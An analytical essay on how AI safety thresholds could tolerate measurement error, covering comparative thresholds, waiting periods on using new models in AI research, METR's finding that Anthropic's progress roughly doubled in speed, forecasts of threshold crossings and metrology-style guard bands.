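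The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model above the limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations meets this condition. Brundage and colleagues similarly define frontier AI, the subject of their proposed audits, as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

If a model counts as frontier only when its capabilities are close to those of the best models, the threshold rises as AI improves. In November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a week. If that length doubles every four months, the best models a year later will complete tasks eight times as long, and a model limited to one-week tasks will be about to drop out of the frontier even though it is no safer. That may be acceptable for deciding which companies auditors should prioritize. A safety law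 would also need to keep covering any model it had once covered, or set a fixed capability level above which every model is covered.

Marginal-risk clauses compare a model with what people could already get elsewhere. OpenAI's clause permits it to relax safeguards after a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. According to the survey *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a model crosses Amazon's cyber threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Meta compares some automated attacks with the price of similar services on the black market. Magic, a smaller AI developer, has a threshold that includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws.

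The argument for these clauses is that withholding a model deprives legitimate users of a product but does little to hinder attackers if they can freely use an equally capable one. However, publicly available tools include other companies' AI models, so Amazon's threshold can rise whenever a competitor releases a better one. Each release may add little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

### Amodei's waiting period

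In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a comparative threshold for when companies may use new models in AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. The developer of a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

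Nobody would have to establish how dangerous the new model was, and a false alarm would keep the developer from using one model for one purpose for two or three months. But regulators would still have to define "significantly greater". Suppose they chose a horizon 50 percent longer than that of the model already in use, with each horizon uncertain by a factor of 2. If the correlation between the two models' errors were 0.8, evaluators would wrongly hold back a model with a horizon 20 percent longer about one time in six, and wrongly clear one with a horizon twice as long about one time in ten. At a correlation of 0.4, each mistake would happen roughly a quarter of the time.

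Forecasters disagree with Amodei less about the mechanism than about how much time it would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two analyses aren't independent, because both use a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

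Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model held back for 60 days has a horizon only about 1.4 times that of the model it will replace.

Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. As the proposal is worded, a developer might avoid waiting altogether by making each model only slightly better than the last.

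### Ten gains of 20 percent

Suppose Osprey is the first of ten successors to Heron, each with a horizon 20 percent longer than the one before. The tenth has a horizon 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2, times as long as Heron's. If Heron's true horizon is 30 hours, the second successor is past the 40-hour threshold, and the tenth reaches 186 hours. If horizons double every four months, the tenth successor arrives less than 11 months after Heron.

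The table shows the true gains under a rule that requires a full assessment when a model is at least 1.5 times as good as its reference model.

| Successor | Horizon | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the last model assessed | Compared with Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Osprey) | 36 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 43 hours | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 52 hours | 1.2 | 1.73: assess | 1.73 |
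| 4 | 62 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 75 hours | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 90 hours | 1.2 | 1.73: assess | 2.99 |
| 7 | 107 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 129 hours | 1.2 | 1.44 | 4.30 |
| 9 | 155 hours | 1.2 | 1.73: assess | 5.16 |
| 10 | 186 hours | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.19 |

If the developer compares each model with its predecessor, the rule applies only if measurement error makes a step look larger than it is. Comparing each model with the last one assessed is better and leads to three assessments, but the reference moves up after each one. If all three assessments are a little too lenient, the developer ends up at 186 hours without a large jump.

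A fixed reference model prevents this. The developer could agree, for instance, to stop clearing models by comparison once the total gain over Heron exceeds a factor of 2, which happens at the fourth successor. From then on, it would need direct evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. Regular assessments complement this limit because they can find a danger before the total gain reaches it.

Total gains are also easier to measure than single steps. A factor of 6.2 would stand out even if the models shared none of their measurement error. Finding tasks that suit both ends of the series is difficult, since a suite that was right for Heron may be saturated ten models later. The developer would have to keep Heron available and run it again whenever the suite changed. It could also use several reference models, in case Heron did unusually well on the chosen tasks and made every successor's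 gain look smaller. Comparing a new model with the average of four similar references instead of one would cut the typical error by about a fifth.

If two companies take turns releasing models that are each 20 percent better than the other's latest, each can truthfully say that it added little to what was already available, even as the total increase becomes large. A baseline with a fixed date, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021 or Anthropic's of a world with 2023 AI, stops a competitor's release from changing the threshold. But a cautious company may then have to hold back a model while a less cautious one sells something similar, which marginal-risk clauses are meant to avoid.

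### When the reference model is unsafe

A model that is no more capable than an unsafe one may be just as unsafe. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI research. If they had, any model that Anthropic cleared because it was no better at research than those models could be past the threshold too.

A full assessment of the reference model reduces this danger, although the assessment can be wrong. Developers could limit the damage by recording which reference model they used to clear each new model. If they later found a reference model to be dangerous, they would know which decisions to reopen.

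The reference model's safety record also depends on how people could use it. If Fable 5 causes no disaster while filters block dangerous requests, that shows little about the safety of an equally capable model without filters, or one whose weights a thief could copy. The EU code deals with this by including safeguards in the comparison.

### Choosing a yardstick

Two models can score the same on one measure and very differently on another. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that pretraining loss doesn't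 depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of what makes them useful.

Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A rule based on loss alone would have treated them as equally capable. It would also give companies a reason to seek more of their gains from reinforcement learning.

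The Epoch Capabilities Index instead joins many benchmarks through item response theory, a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

expected score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α<sub>b</sub> determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a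 steeper slope.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose Wren scores 50 percent on one benchmark and Heron scores 73 percent. With a slope of 0.125, Heron is 8 points ahead on the capability scale. On a harder benchmark with the same slope, Heron scores 27 percent and a newer model, Kite, scores 50 percent, so Kite is 8 points ahead of Heron. Kite is therefore 16 points ahead of Wren, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

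Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The index is useful for following AI over many years because it works despite the missing scores, but they weaken the argument that errors cancel. The gap between Wren and Kite depends on Heron's results on both benchmarks, and Heron may be unusually good at one of them. Running the new model and the reference on the same benchmarks with the same software would be safer for a trigger. A regulator using the index would also have to specify a version, because a model's score can change when Epoch adds results for other models.

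A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. When models have different strengths, less of their measurement error cancels in a comparison. Choosing a reference model from the same developer should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will cancel. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both came from Anthropic, yet the ratio of their horizons depended heavily on whether the suite included the public tasks.

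The danger is greater with a specialized model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that such a model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field. A model trained mainly on virology could rank below an ordinary chatbot and still be more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Epoch has a separate index for cybersecurity, and a trigger for biological risk would need a similar one.

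### From an index to a danger level

The index has no natural zero or unit. If Epoch added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the predicted scores. The predictions would also stay the same if Epoch doubled every capability and difficulty and halved the slopes. These scales all fit the data equally well, so the choice among them is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

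Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed by definition, and the interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* reports that the latest method also allows direct comparisons between models. A rule could therefore require a new assessment after a gain of, say, 5 points over the last model assessed. At the recent pace of 14 points a year reported by Epoch, that would happen about every four months.

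Such a rule can't show that a score of 160 is dangerous. Harm depends on what a model can do in the world, so a score can be used to judge harm only if the index is connected to something outside it. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring. Analysts first estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then work out how difficulty relates to an outside measure, such as the time a person needs, and express each model's capability in that measure. For this to be valid, the tasks must represent the real work of interest, and the outside measure must predict which tasks are hard for models.

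Ho and colleagues anchored their index to METR's time horizons with the formula

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C<sub>m</sub>* − 4.58)

The two measures are closely related, with an *R*² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For GPT-5, the formula gives a time horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. When the index was launched, a doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 5 points on Epoch's current scale, so the ten gains of 20 percent would add up to roughly 13 points.

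But anchoring brings back the error that the comparison removed. If METR's suite makes every horizon twice as long as it should be, every horizon calculated from the index will be too long by the same factor. A horizon in hours also does not measure harm.

For biological weapons, a threshold would be better based on trials in which novices work with and without several different models. Suppose novices got little help from models that scored 140 and 150 on a biology index, and a great deal from one that scored 160. The developer could treat 150 as the highest score for which it has evidence of safety, and compare later models with the model that scored 150. The trials would be slow and would cover only a few laboratory tasks, but the developer wouldn't need to run new ones for every release. It would need to repeat them when novices became more skilled at using AI, because the same model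 could then give them more help.

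## Thresholds based on the speed of progress

Developers that compare each new model with an older one can also measure how quickly the gap grows. A policy could require action when progress speeds up, as the companies' speed thresholds for AI research do, or it could use the current speed to forecast when models will reach a dangerous level and require action before then. Both approaches have the advantage that task-sampling error affects trends less than levels. However, a change in the trend is harder to measure than the trend itself, and a forecast still has to start from a measured level.

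### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's speed threshold, which is met when AI progress reaches twice the normal rate, had its most thorough test from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, did not ask to try those models.

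Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that evaluators can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores rose before and after October 2025.

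| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Every figure is above 1, so progress very probably sped up. Whether it doubled depends on the analysis. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. A wrong assumption could stretch only the upper part of the scale, which would make the newest models seem to gain faster than they really do.

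METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. If its earlier pace had been 20 percent faster, the main estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

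METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of normal progress in one, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on AI's share.

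Outsiders can't check most of this. METR also could not describe estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, or forecasts for future models. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to progress faster.

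### Verdicts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic announced in a November 10 amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold. Zinner compared the three versions of the relevant paragraph. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. The third version bases the determination on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones.

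A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because a speed threshold describes a company's research over time and can be met without any single model crossing it. There may therefore be no particular release to hold back when it is met.

The filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the acceleration it predicts. If a company can act on expectations, it can act before the evidence is complete, but the threshold becomes difficult to enforce. If Anthropic had not disclosed its expectations, nobody outside the company could have shown that it had met the threshold on that basis. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further than the company and interprets METR's evidence as showing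 that the acceleration had already passed the threshold.

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI is automating some parts of the work, but people are still involved.

Automating some parts of AI research may not speed up the whole process if the other parts take most of the time. Google DeepMind's speed threshold applies only when the use of AI has made progress faster, so even a clear jump in scores would not meet it if the company attributed the jump to more chips.

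### Why a change in speed is hard to measure

Analysts can use the whole record to estimate a speed. To estimate a change in speed they have to split the record, and each part then has fewer models over a shorter time. For *N* models released at regular intervals over a period *P*, the sum that determines the precision of the slope is roughly

Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² ≈ *NP*²/12

Halving both *N* and *P* gives the slope of each half eight times the variance of the slope of the whole record. Subtracting one half's slope from the other's adds their variances, so the change in slope has 16 times the variance of the whole record's slope. Its typical error is therefore about four times as large.

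The earlier example had ten models over 24 months, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors and models typically half a doubling above or below the trend. The uncertainty in the overall slope was ±18 percent. If analysts split this record and measure a doubling time of four months in the first year and two months in the second, the measured speed-up is a factor of 2, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.2.

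A single jump can also look like a change in speed. If one release brings an extra year's worth of normal progress, models from the start and end of the year in which it occurs will be two years of normal progress apart. Only later models can show whether the faster pace lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make a lasting change more plausible, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

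Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress across the whole field. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted held-out results. Three measures, including the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was one line for older models and another, about two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, with a single jump between them. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

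The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Epoch's analysts also had to check that more frequent releases were not making progress look faster than it was.

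### Does the cause matter?

Two companies progressing at the same speed now may progress at very different speeds later. If a company doubled its pace by buying more chips, its future pace depends on how many more it can buy. If AI is doing the research, each better model could speed up the work on the next one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

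Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about what the acceleration will lead to. Part of the recent gain came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress.

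Cotra's argument shows how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, where computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold progress in a year instead of ninefold. If computing still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, or three normal years' progress in one. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental computing matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing for experiments, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take nine times the labor.

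Cotra gives a range of four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten times now, because the easiest improvements are already gone. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's current figure, but METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

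Computing for experiments could change the calculation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing as well. The post uses the formula

software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Under this formula, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labor if research compute grows as usual, but only three times if research compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. METR's finding about training compute doesn't establish whether research compute grew faster than usual, because a company can spend more on experiments without training its main models any faster. The incentive is plausible, but it isn't evidence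 of what Anthropic spent.

It is unclear even how to assign credit for faster progress. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused the purchase, but the added computing power also contributed to the faster progress. Anthropic's threshold avoids some of this dispute because automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. That could be true whether AI's share is 80 percent or somewhat under half.

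Whether we need to know the cause of faster progress also depends on what the threshold requires. Faster progress leaves less time to find dangerous abilities, whatever the cause, so speed alone could justify more frequent testing. A rule that restricts the use of AI in research needs evidence that AI is causing the faster progress. If extra computing were the main cause, restricting research compute, as Tadepalli proposes, would slow progress more than restricting the use of AI.

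### Forecasting the date of a crossing

A threshold based on a forecast would apply when models are likely to reach a dangerous level within a set time. If the best model has a horizon *H*<sub>0</sub> at time *t*<sub>0</sub>, the doubling time is *d*, and the dangerous level is *H*<sup>∗</sup>, an exponential trend reaches that level at

*T* = *t*<sub>0</sub> + *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*H*<sup>∗</sup>/*H*<sub>0</sub>)

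The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold. Heron's measured horizon of 30 hours is 0.42 doublings below the 40-hour threshold. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, Heron's successors should reach 40 hours in about a month and a half.

If Heron's true horizon is half or twice the measured 30 hours, the date moves by one doubling time. The table shows the effect for the 40-hour threshold and for one at 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

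| Heron's true horizon | 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 40 hours, doubling every 7 months | 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | In 5.1 months | In 9.9 months | In 25.4 months | In 49.4 months |
| 30 hours | In 1.5 months | In 2.9 months | In 21.8 months | In 42.4 months |
| 60 hours | 2.1 months ago | 4.1 months ago | In 18.2 months | In 35.4 months |

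The date of crossing the distant threshold depends most on the doubling time. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 brings the date forward by more than 20 months, while a factor-of-2 error in the measured level moves it by one doubling time, either 3.6 or 7 months. For the near threshold, the same change in doubling time moves the central estimate by only about six weeks, and whether Heron has already crossed the threshold depends on the error in the measured level.

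So a well-measured trend helps least when a decision is closest. Even if Heron's developer knew that the doubling time was exactly 3.6 months, the possible dates would still span more than seven months. The danger level is also uncertain. If models become dangerous at 20 hours instead of 40, the date again moves by one doubling time, and the developer cannot determine which figure is right from data on the speed of progress.

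The developer could instead define the threshold as eight times Heron's horizon on the same suite. An error that multiplies both horizons by the same factor would cancel, and the threshold would be three doubling times away. But this threshold would only compare a model with Heron, so the developer would still need separate evidence that a model with eight times Heron's horizon is dangerous.

Forecasts are more useful for preparation. A company that needs a year to strengthen its security can start when the earliest plausible date for crossing the threshold is a year away. If the forecast is off by 3.6 months, which is one doubling time, the company may finish somewhat early or late, but it will have done most of the work by the time the threshold is crossed.

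### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The best model when she made the forecast, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

Opus 4.6 came out in February and was measured at about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach Cotra's median forecast, and more than ten months of the year remained. By March 5 she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

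The November update's estimate of a week of work, about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below 100 hours. The January forecast was probably too low, but the March revision may have gone too far in response to one uncertain measurement, since the interval for Opus 4.6 reached down almost to the level of Opus 4.5. The comparison is only approximate because the November suite includes more open-ended work than the one she had in mind.

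In November 2025, Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours was three doublings short of 40 hours. Models would reach 40 hours in August 2027 at the long-run doubling time of seven months, but in November 2026 at a doubling time of four months. A developer that used the long-run trend to schedule its safeguards for 40-hour models would have them ready about nine months late if the faster trend held.

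Experts also underestimated how much the pace would increase. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Letting developers act on their expectations gives an early warning only if those expectations don't lag behind actual progress.

### Slow approaches, jumps and delayed evidence

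Models can reach a dangerous level without progress speeding up. If horizons doubled only once a year, those of the best models would grow from 30 hours to 240 in three years without ever triggering a threshold based on faster progress. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months would also be enough without further acceleration, since it means roughly tenfold growth every year. A speed threshold therefore can't replace a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It is better suited to AI research, where the speed of progress is itself part of the danger.

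A single model can jump well ahead of the trend. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that the measured horizon of Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. At one doubling every four months, the horizon should have grown by only about 40 percent in that time. A forecast based on GPT-5.2's six hours would have put the 10-hour mark almost three months away, but Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours after only two months. If the jump was real, a developer waiting for the forecast date would have acted about a month too late.

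Evidence of a faster pace also takes time to accumulate. Suppose a company knows that its models' horizons normally double every four months, and they start doubling every two months instead. If it finishes a model every two months, with the same measurement error and scatter as in the ten-model example, it would need about five models, covering eight months, for an 80 percent chance of showing that the pace had changed. By then its best horizon would be 16 times as long as at the start, compared with four times at the normal pace.

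Companies can look for earlier signs in their research, but these are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. More code can speed up research, but some experiments still have to wait for computing power, and some ideas fail.

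Developers also control much of the evidence. If a company uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, public release dates will show the gain six months late. For unreleased models, METR instead used the date when most Anthropic employees got access. A developer could make its progress look slower by reporting mostly saturated benchmarks, where a better model can hardly score higher. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming more saturated.

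A legal threshold based on the speed of progress would need dated records of internal models and a set of tests that the developer can't change after seeing the results. Evaluators would also need a legal right to that information. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests for data, and METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

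## Making absolute thresholds tolerate error

A model can be dangerous even if it is no better than its competitors and progress is slow, so some thresholds have to refer to absolute capability levels. Engineers and traffic police also apply fixed limits to uncertain measurements, and AI developers could borrow their rules for doing so. Better task suites would reduce the measurement uncertainty.

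### Guard bands

In metrology, the science of measurement, a guard band is a safety margin between the limit and the measured value that triggers action. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an edition of the international guide JCGM 106, explains how to choose one. An item that measures just inside the limit has nearly a 50 percent chance of actually being outside. An inspector can reduce the chance of accepting an item that is outside the limit by accepting only items that measure well inside it, which the guide calls guarded acceptance.

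Suppose a developer needs stricter security for any model with a true time horizon of 16 hours or more, and its test is uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions. The typical error *s* is then 0.51 doublings. A one-sided 95 percent margin is 1.645 typical errors, so

guard band = 1.645 × 0.51 = 0.84 doublings

action limit = 16/2<sup>0.84</sup> ≈ 9 hours

The developer applies the stricter security once a model's measured horizon reaches nine hours. If the model's true horizon were exactly 16 hours, only one suite in 20 would give a measurement below nine. An industrial standard described in the guide has a default margin of two typical errors, which would lower the action limit to just under eight hours.

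Police need a margin on the other side of the limit, because they want to be sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. In the guide's example, the radar has a typical error of 2 percent, so police who want 99.9 percent certainty that a driver exceeded 100 km/h should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. The time horizon has a typical error of about 42 percent. A regulator that wanted 95 percent certainty before fining a developer for exceeding 16 hours would have to wait for a measurement of about 29 hours. A law could avoid this gap by making a nine-hour measurement the legal trigger. The regulator would then have to prove only what the test result was, but the law would have to specify the test suite in advance.

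### The cost of each mistake

A wider guard band prevents missed crossings but causes more false alarms. In another of the guide's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors a factory makes are out of specification. With a small guard band, inspectors catch nine of the ten but also reject seven good ones. So 44 percent of the rejected resistors are good, which the guide treats as the trade-off for shipping very few bad ones.

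How wide the band should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed crossing, and *p* the probability that the model is really past the limit. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The table applies this rule to the 16-hour limit, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It assumes that the developer had no view of the model's horizon before the test.

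| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability of a crossing is above | Action limit | How much earlier the developer acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 16 hours | No earlier |
| 9 times | 10% | 10.2 hours | 2.4 months |
| 19 times | 5% | 8.9 hours | 3.0 months |
| 99 times | 1% | 7.0 hours | 4.3 months |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 5.4 hours | 5.7 months |

Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, but the timing of action depends little on the answer. Someone who thinks it is 999 times as bad would act less than three months earlier than someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad.

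False alarms take up developers' engineering time and delay sales, and tighter security can slow research by making it harder for staff to use the model. Users lose access to a useful model, or it refuses their harmless requests. A biologist working on a vaccine, for instance, may get fewer answers because of a filter meant to prevent misuse. Failing to detect that a model has crossed a threshold can do much more damage, and that damage may be impossible to undo, since a developer can't recall stolen weights.

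Some safeguards are also more burdensome than others, so one threshold can have several action limits. A developer that has already built a filter could turn it on at five hours, strengthen its security at nine, and halt development only near 16. Anthropic's precautionary decisions on biology already work like an unstated guard band, but nobody outside the company can check its width.

### What the margin has to cover

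The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice already commits developers that sign it to including a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of weaknesses in the tests, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, improvements in the model after testing, and the chance that safeguards fail. Signatories must also describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. The chapter doesn't specify how large a margin should be, so two companies could both comply with very different ones.

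Some of these uncertainties widen the guard band only slightly. ErnestScribbler found that noise in the human completion times widens METR's intervals by 14 percent, which would lower the action limit from 8.9 to 8.2 hours. Predictable gains lower the limit more. If better tools will probably lengthen the model's horizon by half a doubling after release, the developer should subtract that half doubling too, which lowers the limit from 8.9 to 6.3 hours.

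Saturation matters even more because it widens the upper side of the interval, which determines whether a model might be past the threshold. The interval for Opus 4.5, for example, extended past 20 hours. If its upper half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the one-sided 95 percent limit is about 16 hours, so Opus 4.5 would have triggered the stricter security even though it measured under five hours. The saturated suite would make the developer act about three months sooner than the nine-hour limit would.

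A guard band based on the sampling error does not protect against a test that is wrong in the same direction every time. The metrology guide assumes that the people measuring have already corrected for all known errors of this kind. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. METR disputes the reasoning, but an error of that size would be four times as large as the guard band. Leaving a known error uncorrected gives the developer a hidden extra margin if the error makes horizons too long, and can use up the whole guard band if it makes them too short.

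### Would every new model count as a crossing?

Even with measurements this uncertain, a single threshold and a reasonably good test don't require a margin so wide that nearly every new model would trigger the safeguards. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and horizons double every 3.6 months. With the nine-hour action limit, an average of about 1.5 models would trigger the safeguards while their true horizons were still below 16 hours, compared with 0.4 without a guard band. The developer would miss an average of 0.02 models past 16 hours, or one for every 50 such thresholds, instead of 0.4. Soon afterwards, every new leading model would be past 16 hours anyway.

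The objection is stronger in other situations. If the test is as uncertain as it was for Opus 4.5, the number of false alarms roughly doubles to three. If a suite is so saturated that the interval has no upper limit, no model can be shown to be below any threshold. Guard bands also cover more of the range when thresholds are close together. With thresholds at 16, 32 and 64 hours, each band would cover 84 percent of the gap below its threshold, and most models would fall inside one. With thresholds a factor of 8 apart, the bands would cover 28 percent. False alarms also last longer when progress is slow. If horizons doubled once a year, a developer would spend ten months in the band instead of three.

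### Designing the suite

A developer can narrow the guard band by testing on more tasks, but it first has to say which population the tasks represent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Capability thresholds should be based on generalized accuracy, which has wider confidence intervals. For Heron, the population could be the projects in the company's records.

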